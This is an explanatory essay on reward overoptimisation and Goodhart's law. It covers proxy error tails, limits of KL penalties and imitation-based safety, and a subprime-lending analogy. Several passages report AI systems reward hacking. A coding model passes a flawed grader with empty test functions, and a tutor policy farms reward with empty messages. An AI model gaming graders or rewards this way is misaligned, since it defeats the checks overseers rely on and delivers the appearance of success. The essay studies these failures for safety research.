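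The recommender simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang is a little closer to practice. Its measure underestimates how strongly past recommendations shape a user's tastes. Measure and goal had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 candidate algorithms, but the algorithm that scored highest on the measure reached only 986 on the goal, while the best candidate reached 56,539.

It is unclear whether real reward errors are heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that heavy tails are common in markets, networks and word frequencies, and that feedback between an algorithm and its users may produce more of them. This is suggestive, but the evidence they cite is about the quantities themselves, not the errors in a score. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of the tails in real applications. For now, the main direct measurements are of reward models for language, which the next section covers.

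Capping the score does not solve the problem. Suppose users rate recommendations from 1 to 5, and one recommendation in a million leads to a ruinous loss that nobody connects with it. The rating may still be 5, so the error is as large as the loss. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make the general point that if the proxy has no long tail, the upper tail of the error is essentially the lower tail of the goal. A proxy that omits rare disasters therefore has heavy-tailed errors whenever the losses from those disasters are heavy-tailed.

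### Why the turning point appears

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric reason why a policy that improves steadily during training can suddenly start to get worse. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to raise its total reward. In the settings the paper covers, a policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Each policy is then a point, and the possible points fill a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and training moves the policy roughly along the route that raises the proxy reward fastest.

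A fenced field gives a two-dimensional version. Let the proxy increase towards the east and the true objective in the direction 60° north of east. Someone who walks east gains on both until they reach a fence that runs from north-west to south-east. They can then raise the proxy further only by following the fence south-east, where each metre adds 0.71 to the proxy and subtracts 0.26 from the true objective. As in the staffing example, the damage starts when the search can no longer raise the proxy without giving something up.

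The same geometry gives a rule for stopping. Suppose the designers don't know the true objective's exact direction but are confident that it lies within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy's. If a metre in the proxy's direction adds 1 to the proxy, they should stop once a metre of progress adds less than $\sin\theta$. With $\theta = 60°$ the limit is 0.87, and the walker stops at the fence. With $\theta = 40°$ the limit is 0.64, so the walker may continue along it. Continuing is right because even the least favourable true objective within 40° gains 0.09 per metre.

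Karwowski and colleagues tested the effect of optimising a proxy reward harder on grids, a cliff-edge walking task, randomly generated environments and branching trees, all small enough to solve almost exactly. They blended pairs of random rewards to produce proxies at different distances from the true reward. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell. This rate depends on how they generated the rewards and environments, so it is weak evidence about proxies that people design with care. It does show that a decline is common but not universal.

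Their stopping rule prevented the decline every time, but it lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It loses this much because it stops as soon as the reward would begin to fall under *any* possible true objective within the angle, even though it would still rise under most of them. The rule also depends on a correct value for $\theta$, since it may offer no protection if the true objective lies outside the angle. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from a costly but reliable source such as expert judgement. A lender could do the same by waiting for the repayment records of a small sample of loans.

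### Measuring the rise and fall in language models

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. Developers often train a language model against a *reward model*, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human labels are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the "gold" score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels, then optimised against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

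They measured the amount of optimisation by *KL divergence*, which compares the optimised policy $\pi$ with the *base policy* $\pi_0$ from which it started:

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The sum is over possible answers $y$, and the unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy puts more probability on answers that were rare under the old one.

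One way to optimise needs no further training. In *best-of-n sampling*, the base policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Gao and colleagues calculate the divergence for this method as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 0.6 nats for 4 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and about 10 for 60,000. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, two curves fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

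Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. Both curves rise, peak and fall. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and loses all its gains at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning (RL) curve loses its gains at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then held for up to 60,000, so it does more than fit the data they used to choose it.

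Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so the number of nats that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so performance declined more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

Independent normal errors cannot produce a falling curve, so the fall must have another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation leads to answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. They also calculate that retraining the proxy on fresh labels $k$ times during optimisation would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold reward, assuming the constants stay the same each time.

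The main limitation is that the gold reward is a network of the same general kind as the proxies, so it may make some of the same errors. The experiment also leaves out the gap between what human labellers choose and what they want. For example, they may choose an answer that only looks correct.

### What later work has changed

The 2022 RL curve also fits results from direct alignment methods, which adjust the policy straight from people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) replaces the gold reward with a win rate, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 prefers the policy's answer. The curve fits these win rates with half the error of a quadratic. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in win rate and may have made it worse. Overoptimisation therefore doesn't require a separate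 reward model, though the judge was again a model.

Gao and colleagues had found no simple formula for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model the true rewards of the possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy with a divergence of at most $K$ that learns from $C$ comparisons can then improve on the base policy by at most

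$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pC)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The part that depends on $K$ explains why the square root of KL divergence kept appearing in the earlier results. Picking the best of 100 answers gives a KL divergence of 3.6 nats, which puts the ceiling at 2.7 standard deviations. The highest of 100 normal draws averages about 2.5, which is close to that ceiling. The other part limits how much optimisation the data can support. Ten times as many comparisons support only about 2.3 more nats of optimisation, and going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by roughly 40%.

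Aouad and colleagues tested the data part with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, over that same range of comparisons. They took the highest gold reward that each proxy achieved on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. A curve in $\sqrt{\log C}$ explained between 95% and 99% of the variation, far more than a straight line or a square root of $C$. For the smallest proxies, a curve in $\log C$ fitted about equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the finding that extra data has steeply diminishing returns. They used best-of-$n$ and reweighted existing answers, but did not train any policies.

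The formula gives a ceiling on gains, which explains why they level off but not why they reverse. In the theory behind it, the proxy equals the average true reward given the data, and optimising such a proxy cannot lower the true reward on average. The true reward can decline only if the proxy is systematically wrong, for instance because it overrates unfamiliar answers. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' earlier explanation.

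### When a proxy stays useful

A proxy can even become more accurate as selection on it gets stronger, if the goal has more extreme values than the error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between goal and measure approaches 1 among the top scorers. If a few research projects are worth a thousand times the typical one and reviewers make moderate errors, the project with the top score is very probably one of those few. This result offers a lender little reassurance, because the extreme values in lending are losses. If the proxy counts approvals, every large loss is a large error in the applicant's favour.

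Even where the error has the heavier tail, the damage may come too late to matter. In one example, where the true value and the error both follow power laws and the measure is very accurate, the damage begins only when selection reaches about one candidate in four million. Someone comparing ten options would never notice it, but an automated search over millions of policies could reach that level.

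Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that optimisation of general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit. They consider the strong form of Goodhart's law the plausible default, since the milder forms need special conditions. Experiments by Karwowski and colleagues give some reason to doubt that default, because about four in five cases showed no decline. The claim about the breaking point is also too strong for settings where someone can check the true objective. Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for proxies of different sizes because they could compare them with the gold reward.

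The argument is more persuasive when the true objective is slow or difficult to observe. The lender could find the peak by plotting repayments against approvals, but only after the program had been lending beyond it for years.

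## Why is staying close to past behaviour not enough to keep an optimiser safe?

A developer who cannot tell when optimisation will start to do damage can still limit how far it moves a policy from behaviour that people already trust. In language model training, the usual tool is the *KL penalty*, which reduces the reward when the policy departs from the base policy. The penalty often helps, but its weaknesses mostly involve outputs that the base policy produces with very low but nonzero probability, and optimising for high scores tends to find such outputs.

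### What the penalty does

An answer that the new policy gives ten times as often as the base policy adds log 10, or 2.3 nats, to the KL divergence, multiplied by the share of the time that the new policy gives it. Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$E_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $r$ is the proxy reward, $\pi_0$ is the base policy and $\lambda$ is the price of each nat. This problem has an exact solution, which Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use as their starting point:

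$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}.$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, and a smaller $\lambda$ makes that factor grow faster.

Suppose a base model gives dull answers 90% of the time, good answers 9.9% of the time and exploits, which the reward model overrates, 0.1% of the time. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, but their true values are 0, 1 and −10.

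| Penalty $\lambda$ | KL divergence (nats) | Good answers | Exploits | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 15.3% | 0.3% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 22.9% | 0.6% | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 43.4% | 3.2% | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 2.67 | 58.2% | 32.1% | −2.63 |

With a penalty of 1, the policy gives good answers more than twice as often and exploits remain rare, but with a penalty of 0.25, exploits make up a third of the answers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show more generally that the gap between optimising the true reward and optimising a flawed proxy grows as the proxy's errors get larger and as the penalty falls.

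Developers use the penalty partly because the reward model learned from a limited range of answers. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) say the penalty's main purpose is to keep the policy within a range where the reward model's errors are small. Developers also treat a low divergence as a rough sign that the new policy still has the base model's general abilities, which the reward model doesn't measure.

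Another advantage of KL divergence over simpler measures is that it is infinite if a policy ever gives an answer that the base policy never gives. Total variation distance measures only how much probability has moved, so shifting 1% of answers to a disastrous one gives a distance of 0.01 whether the base policy gave that answer sometimes or never. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that under a limit on total variation, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest expected reward. When those actions are bad, only bad behaviour becomes more likely, even if the base policy is perfectly trustworthy.

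### An imitation is not the person it imitates

The base policy is usually a model of the trusted behaviour. A lender may trust its loan officers, but the program would have to stay close to a model fitted to their past decisions. Cohen and colleagues argue that staying close to such a model doesn't reliably keep an optimiser close to what the people themselves would do.

Training the imitation $\beta$ of the trusted policy $\tau$ makes $\text{KL}(\tau\|\beta)$ small, and the penalty on the optimised policy $\pi$ makes $\text{KL}(\pi\|\beta)$ small. Together, these do not guarantee that $\pi$ is close to $\tau$, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. With an ordinary distance, that inequality would limit how far $\pi$ could be from $\tau$, just as two sides of a triangle limit the length of the third.

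Suppose there is one bad action, which the trusted people never take. The imitation takes it 1% of the time, and so does the optimised policy. Then

$$\text{KL}(\pi\|\beta) = 0, \qquad \text{KL}(\tau\|\beta) = -\log 0.99 \approx 0.01, \qquad \text{KL}(\pi\|\tau) = \infty.$$

The last divergence is infinite because the optimised policy sometimes does things the trusted people never do. The same construction works however small we require the first two divergences to be.

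An error of 1% might be tolerable on its own, but an optimiser can amplify it. Making an action certain requires a KL divergence of $-\log q$ nats from the base policy, where $q$ is the action's probability under that policy, so an action with a probability of 1% requires 4.6 nats. The imitation cannot avoid the problem by setting $q$ to zero, because a finite record seldom proves that someone would never do something. A standard estimate, Laplace's rule, gives an action that has not occurred in $n$ similar decisions a probability of $1/(n+2)$. Making that action certain requires 9.2 nats after 10,000 decisions and 13.8 after a million, so a hundred times as much data increases the required divergence by only half. In a situation unlike any in the record, $n$ is effectively zero and the required divergence is 0.7 nats.

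### Why more data helps so slowly

Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised imitator called Solomonoff induction. Its probability for the next action is a weighted average of the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the trusted people's record. Each program starts with a weight of $2^{-\text{length}}$, with length measured in bits, and gains weight when it predicts the record well.

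Now let $E$ be an event that has not yet happened. One example in the paper is the first time that the next action will probably send an email to the White House. Theorem 1 concerns the moment when $E$ occurs. For any target $v$ below the best expected reward that the imitator's model of the world allows, there is a policy that beats the target and whose divergence from the imitator, in bits, is less than

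$$\Delta = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi).$$

A bit is 0.69 nats. $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes a given object, $U$ is the reward function, and $\xi$ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant $d$ covers general code, such as a search through possible policies. The last term is included because that search needs the product $v\xi$ as an input. Choosing a convenient target can make the product simpler, though it may reduce the reward.

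The proof pairs each program that might describe the trusted people with a twin that behaves identically until $E$ happens and then switches to the high-reward policy. Adding the switch takes at most $\Delta$ extra bits, so the twin's starting weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's. The two programs make the same predictions until $E$ happens, so no amount of earlier data can change their relative weights. When $E$ happens, at least a fraction $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total weight is on programs that switch to the high-reward policy. An optimiser can follow those programs for a one-time penalty of at most $\Delta$ bits, however long it continues and however careful the trusted people were.

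That fixed amount of divergence could still be large. Thirty extra bits would come to 21 nats, but code for a search tree and Bayes' rule would probably take hundreds of bits, and 500 bits is about 350 nats. A limit of 20 nats for one short conversation might therefore rule the policy out. The theorem matters more for a long-running system. If the developer allows a tenth of a nat per message, the system can accumulate 350 nats over 3,500 messages.

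The bound does not contain the number of decisions in the record. More data helps only because simple events are more likely to have happened already, so the next new event takes a longer program to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that rises without limit. One such function, $\log(\log n)$, rises only from 2.6 to 3.3 as $n$ goes from a million to a trillion. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

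The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Such policies are dangerous only where near-maximal reward requires harmful behaviour, which Cohen and colleagues consider plausible for a system that can take control of its own reward. Solomonoff induction also cannot run on a real computer, but they defend it as a model of extremely careful, open-minded reasoning that better imitators might approach.

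### A teacher that learns to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real model by training a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model, wrote the student's replies and served as the teacher's base policy. A smaller model rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher's reward was the sum of these ratings. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

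A fixed penalty per nat of KL divergence proved hard to set. Either the teacher found a strategy whose reward far exceeded the penalty, or the penalty was so high that the teacher learned nothing. Cohen and colleagues therefore built a policy whose total KL divergence over a conversation could not exceed a fixed limit, and tested limits of 10 and 20 nats.

The teachers increasingly sent empty messages. The student often sent an empty reply, which the rating model scored as neutral, at 0.5. Empty exchanges used very few tokens, so many of them fitted into one conversation, each with its own reward. The first few empty messages used most of the teacher's allowed divergence from the base model. Later ones added little because the base model, given a transcript full of empty messages, also predicted more of them. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher could even drop the blank lines between messages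 to make room for more exchanges.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It rated the base model better than the 10-nat teacher in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat teacher in 88.7%. It also rated the base model more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat teacher 96% of the time.

A budget of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that the base model does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had written "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the policy stayed within 10 nats of the base model but moved more than 10 nats away from the people whose writing that model learned to imitate.

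In longer conversations with the same total divergence budget, the 10-nat teacher sent empty messages about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat teacher sent them more often. A low average divergence per token may therefore hide a complete change of behaviour, because the divergence needed for that change can occur at the start.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Theorem 1 relies on behaviour being simple because it maximises reward, but silence is simple for other reasons. The evidence comes from one task with a crude reward, one base model, and three runs at each budget, after Cohen and colleagues discarded a fourth 10-nat run that had gained little reward. The judge was another language model. Still, despite a fairly tight KL limit, the policy found and amplified a simple behaviour that is rare in human writing.

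### Rare answers with enormous scores

The penalty has another weakness that would remain even if the base policy were a perfect copy of trusted people. KL divergence depends on how often the policy gives each answer, and the size of the reward doesn't enter into it. Suppose an exploit has a one in a million chance under the base policy and the new policy uses it 1% of the time. The divergence is

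$$0.01 \log\frac{0.01}{0.000001} + 0.99 \log\frac{0.99}{0.999999} \approx 0.082 \text{ nats}.$$

An exploit that scores 100 raises the average reward by about 1, while one that scores a million raises it by about 10,000. The KL divergence is 0.082 nats in both cases.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the base policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any average reward and any KL limit above zero, there is a policy that exceeds the reward and stays within the limit. The proof raises the chance of scoring above a high threshold $t$ to $c/t$, which adds about $c$ or more to the average reward. The higher $t$ is, the less often the policy has to produce these extreme answers.

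The table shows what it takes to raise the average reward by at least about 10 points in this way. The power-law rewards exceed $t$ with probability $t^{-2.5}$, and the exponential rewards with probability $e^{-t}$.

| Threshold $t$ | How often the new policy exceeds it | Cost with power-law rewards | Cost with exponential rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.12 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0019 nats | 10.0 nats |
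| 10 million | 1 in a million | 0.000025 nats | 10.0 nats |

Under the exponential distribution, extreme answers become rarer so quickly that the penalty never falls. Under the power law, the penalty falls towards zero while the threshold can rise fast enough for the gain to grow.

If the true value of answers is light-tailed, it cannot rise much when the policy barely changes. The policy then gets a huge reward but is no more useful than the base model, an outcome Kwa and colleagues call "catastrophic Goodhart". They also show that the result carries over to language models, where a policy writes an answer one token at a time and gets a reward for the finished text.

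This outcome is possible but not inevitable, because many policies can get a high penalised reward, and the details of training determine which one results. Kwa and colleagues expect the bad outcome to be more likely when a developer sets a fixed limit on the divergence. With rewards this extreme, using the allowed divergence to raise the exploit's score further can increase the reward more than using it to improve ordinary answers. This argument is informal and based on a toy model.

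The result is better when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. Weakening the penalty can then increase the true value without limit, provided the true value has no upper bound. This agrees with the earlier analysis of a score as the goal plus an error.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts by a chat model with the larger one. Most of the scores looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, though the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They then ran an automated search for token sequences that the larger model would score too highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. But it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.4 nats of KL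 divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

Exploits that incur little KL penalty therefore seem unlikely in those two models. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. Kwa and colleagues think the decline in quality Gao and colleagues measured probably arose because errors and true value are not independent, so answers the proxy overrates tend to be worse. If so, the KL penalty alone cannot account for the success of this kind of training so far.

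A developer could prevent the problem by capping the reward, but a trading agent whose penalty for losses is capped would have no reason to prefer a loss at the cap to one a hundred times larger.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) confirms that KL limits can fail in this way and studies a replacement, Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare answers more heavily. For the exploit whose probability rises from one in a million to 1%, the order-2 Rényi divergence is 4.6 nats, while the KL divergence is 0.082. The paper proves that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the expected reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, though not for power laws as extreme as the one in the table. In its experiments, which included deliberate attacks on the reward model, using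 Rényi divergence brought proxy and true reward closer together than a KL penalty did.

### Accurate on past data, wrong where the policy goes

A reward model can also fail without any extreme scores. Developers usually check its accuracy on a sample of past answers, and an answer that is rare in that sample has almost no effect on the average error. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas, 2025), a summary of a conference paper, calls this problem *error-regret mismatch*. It occurs when a reward model has a low average error but optimising it produces a policy with high regret, meaning that the policy falls far short of the best possible one by the true reward.

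One example is a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The reward model has learned to penalise helpful answers, but the same answer can come in countless styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. Suppose that style makes up one in 100,000 training examples, and the correct reward is 1 for a refusal and 0 for the harmful answer. If the reward model mistakenly gives the harmful answer in that style a reward of 2, its average error rises by only 0.00002. A policy that only maximises the reward will give the harmful answer in that style every time.

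In principle, a low enough average error guarantees low regret if the training data gives every possible answer some probability. But the less probable the rarest answer is, the lower the error must be, and for language the required error is far too low to be practical. Adding examples of one bad style leaves others uncovered. Whichever examples the developer chooses, if there are 1,000 separate harmful styles, at least one must make up no more than a thousandth of the data. Lukas reports that, for a given level of error, no data distribution is safe when there are enough bad policies that share no actions.

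The KL penalty makes this failure harder to produce but does not rule it out. Suppose the other answers all score about the same. For the policy to give a bad answer about as often as all others combined, the reward model must overrate that answer by roughly $\lambda \log(1/q)$, where $q$ is the answer's probability under the base policy. With $\lambda = 0.1$, this is 1.4 points for a probability of one in a million and 2.8 points for one in a trillion. The required error only doubles, but its effect on the average error is about 500,000 times smaller. A theorem in the paper shows that training with a KL penalty is unsafe in this sense whenever every prompt has some bad answer that the base policy is unlikely enough to give.

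"Unsafe" here means only that at least one reward model would pass the accuracy test and still lead to a bad policy, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Neural networks often generalise to unfamiliar cases, so a model that penalises bomb instructions in English may also penalise the same instructions with emojis. Lukas expects real systems to do better than the worst case and describes the results as weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use.

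### What the penalty achieves in practice

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports an experiment in which the penalty worked but had a drawback. Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on programming problems with a flawed grader. The grader gave full marks for a correct solution, but also whenever the model wrote its own test function and that function ran without an error, even if it was empty.

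| Training method | Correct solutions | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.0% | 0% |
| No KL penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| KL penalty | 40.7% | 0% |

Without a penalty, about half of the answers used the loophole. The model cheated about as often under a prompt that told it not to. A KL penalty eliminated the cheating, but accuracy rose by only 2.7 points with the penalty, compared with 7.4 without it. Under three other prompts, accuracy with the penalty stayed within two points of the base model. The size of the lost gain is uncertain because accuracy without the penalty had a standard deviation of 6.3 points across runs.

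This is good evidence that a KL penalty can stop a real and easily learned exploit, but the exploit never scored more than a correct solution, so the experiment does not test the heavy-tailed case. The result may also depend more on how training proceeds than on which policy is best under the penalty. The penalty's weight was 0.05. If the base model used an exploit once in a million answers, a policy that always used it would incur a penalty of about 0.7 points, while a successful exploit earned 3. This comparison is rough because the training method rescales rewards, but it suggests that the best policy under the penalty might still cheat on problems it could not solve, and that the penalty worked by keeping training away from that policy. If so, longer or more effective training could bring the cheating back.

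Current training methods seem to earn much less reward than their divergence allows. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the highest reward possible at each level of divergence in two tasks, safety and summarisation. Picking the best of several answers came close to that reward, but two common reinforcement learning methods fell well short. The policies in the theorems of Cohen and colleagues and of Kwa and colleagues gain a lot of reward from very little divergence. Some of the safety of present systems may therefore come from inefficient training, and better algorithms would reduce that safety.

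The loss of accuracy can also be avoided. Zhao and colleagues trained the model under a prompt describing an expert programmer, but applied a KL penalty only to its answers without a system prompt. Cheating stayed at or below 0.2%, and accuracy under the training prompt reached 44.2%. The result is a reason to choose carefully where to apply a KL penalty rather than to abandon it.

Some developers have stopped using the penalty for tasks where fixed rules check the answer. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) explain that the penalty slows training and may not improve results, but they warn that dropping it risks reward hacking when a reward model or another language model does the scoring. The coding experiment shows that a rule-based check can have loopholes too.

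The need for a penalty also depends on how the reward model scores answers when its estimates are uncertain. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but with a reward model trained to give cautious scores, the policy did better without the penalty.

### An imitator that asks for help

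Cohen and colleagues propose making the base policy similarly cautious. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over all the models that might describe the trusted people, so an action keeps some probability if any of those models gives it some. The pessimistic version gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model assigns to it. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

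Suppose three models of a loan officer all fit the records well. For a familiar kind of applicant, they put the chance of approval at 80%, 85% and 90%. The pessimistic imitator approves with probability 80%, refuses with probability 10% and asks for help the other 10% of the time. Few records cover applicants without payslips, so for one of them the three models might put the chance of approval at 0%, 50% and 90%. The imitator then never approves, refuses 10% of the time and asks for help 90% of the time. An optimiser with a finite KL budget can never approve that applicant either.

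This solves the problem caused by the missing triangle inequality. If the set of plausible models includes the true one, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted people would. A policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the people, so limiting the first also limits the second. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as a move from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

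To be of much use, the imitator must also ask for help less often over time. An earlier theorem by Cohen and two co-authors shows that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, taken over all future decisions, is finite. Requests therefore eventually become rare, but the decline can be slow. For example, if the probability of asking at decision $t$ were $t^{-0.34}$, the theorem would be satisfied, but the imitator would still make about 14,000 requests in the first million decisions.

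Nobody can yet build this imitator. The exact version has to compare every program that might describe the trusted people, which no computer can do, and there is no known practical approximation. The threshold for counting a model as "sufficiently plausible" must also be extremely low. To be 99% sure of including the true model, it must be below a hundredth of that model's starting weight, which is $2^{-1000}$ if describing a person's behaviour takes a program of even 1,000 bits. The imitator would then have to consider a vast number of other models, and would probably ask for help constantly at first.

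Cohen and colleagues also accept that people must be available to answer the requests, and that a policy avoiding anything a human might not do will not achieve everything a more capable system could. The guarantee covers only actions that the trusted people never take, so it would not stop a lending program from repeating its loan officers' mistakes.

A rough substitute might be to train several imitators separately and give each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. Cohen and colleagues call this a possible first step but are reluctant to recommend it where a mistake could be catastrophic, because a small group may not include the one model that would have ruled out the harmful action.

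## Why did default models built on past loans fail when lenders were paid for volume?

In the decade before the 2008 financial crisis, many American mortgage lenders earned money when they made a loan and passed most of the later losses to investors. Rating agencies and investors relied on default models fitted to older loans, and those models badly underpredicted defaults on the new ones. Economists still disagree about how much of the failure was due to the lenders' incentives and how much to the fall in house prices.

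### How selling loans changed what lenders looked for

*Securitisation* means pooling many loans and selling claims on the borrowers' payments. The seller usually divides the claims into layers, called tranches. The bottom tranche takes the first losses, and the top one, often rated AAA, loses money only when the tranches below it are exhausted. *The Credit Crisis* (Diamond and Rajan, 2008) explains that securitisation appeals to foreign investors, who could hardly manage a single American mortgage, because pooling spreads the risk over many regions and tranches let each investor choose how much of it to bear.

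Securitisation grew fastest in subprime lending, which mainly serves people with weak credit records. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2008) reports that subprime lending rose from $65 billion in 1995 to $500 billion in 2005. Lenders securitised less than 30% of these loans in 1995 and more than 80% in 2006.

Investors and rating agencies never met the borrowers, so they had to rely on *hard information*, meaning facts that a stranger can check from a file. These were mainly the borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the home's value). A loan officer can also gather *soft information*, such as signs that an applicant may soon lose a job or that an appraiser has inflated the price of the house. Investors can't verify soft information, so they won't pay extra for it. A lender that keeps its loans recovers the cost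 of gathering it through fewer defaults, but a lender that sells them bears the cost and gets little in return.

Diamond and Rajan conclude that lenders stopped collecting soft information and concentrated on good credit scores and low reported loan-to-value ratios. The price of a loan had become a proxy reward that depended only on the reported variables. Lenders remained responsible for the earliest defaults, but this had little effect while house prices were rising, because a borrower in trouble could borrow against the higher value of the house and keep paying.

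### A hundred applicants with the same score

Suppose 100 applicants have identical credit scores and files. Eighty have a 5% chance of default and the other 20 have a 40% chance, but only someone who meets them can tell which group they are in. A careful lender interviews everyone and funds only the 80, while a lender paid per loan skips the interviews and funds all 100. The last row of the table uses the values from the first lending example, where a repaid loan is worth 1 and a default costs 10.

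| | Careful lender | Lender paid per loan |
|---|---|---|
| Loans made | 80 | 100 |
| Expected defaults | 4 | 12 |
| Default rate | 5% | 12% |
| Prediction of a model fitted to the careful lender's loans | 5% | 5% |
| Total value of the loans | 36 | −32 |

The model has correctly learned how often people with this score default *after a careful lender has accepted them*. More records from the same lender would only make the 5% estimate more precise. A safeguard that refused unfamiliar applicants wouldn't help either, because the 20 look exactly like the 80 on file. In the earlier example, the missing payslips at least marked the new applicants as unusual.

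This can happen even if investors understand it perfectly. If they paid the price of a 5% pool, the lender could profit by adding the other 20 borrowers, so investors who foresee this pay only the price of a 12% pool. An honest lender then gets the same low price as a careless one, so it stops interviewing too. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) studies how securitisation changed lending, and an earlier version (2009) includes a theoretical model of it. In that model, lenders collect soft information when they sell a small enough share of their loans, and stop when they sell a large enough share. Investors pay a fair price in both cases, but anyone who uses the old default model to predict defaults on the new loans will be wrong.

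### What the subprime records show

Rajan and colleagues tested this account on securitised subprime loans made between 1997 and 2006. The figures here come from the 2009 version.

If lenders use soft information, they will often charge different interest rates to two borrowers with the same credit score and loan-to-value ratio. Rajan and colleagues found that these two variables explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997, 14% in 2000 and 50% in 2006. Rates also became more alike among borrowers with the same FICO score, the standard American credit score, which usually lies between 500 and 800. The standard deviation of rates fell by about 0.15 percentage points a year for scores below 600, where soft information should matter most, and by about 0.05 points a year for higher scores.

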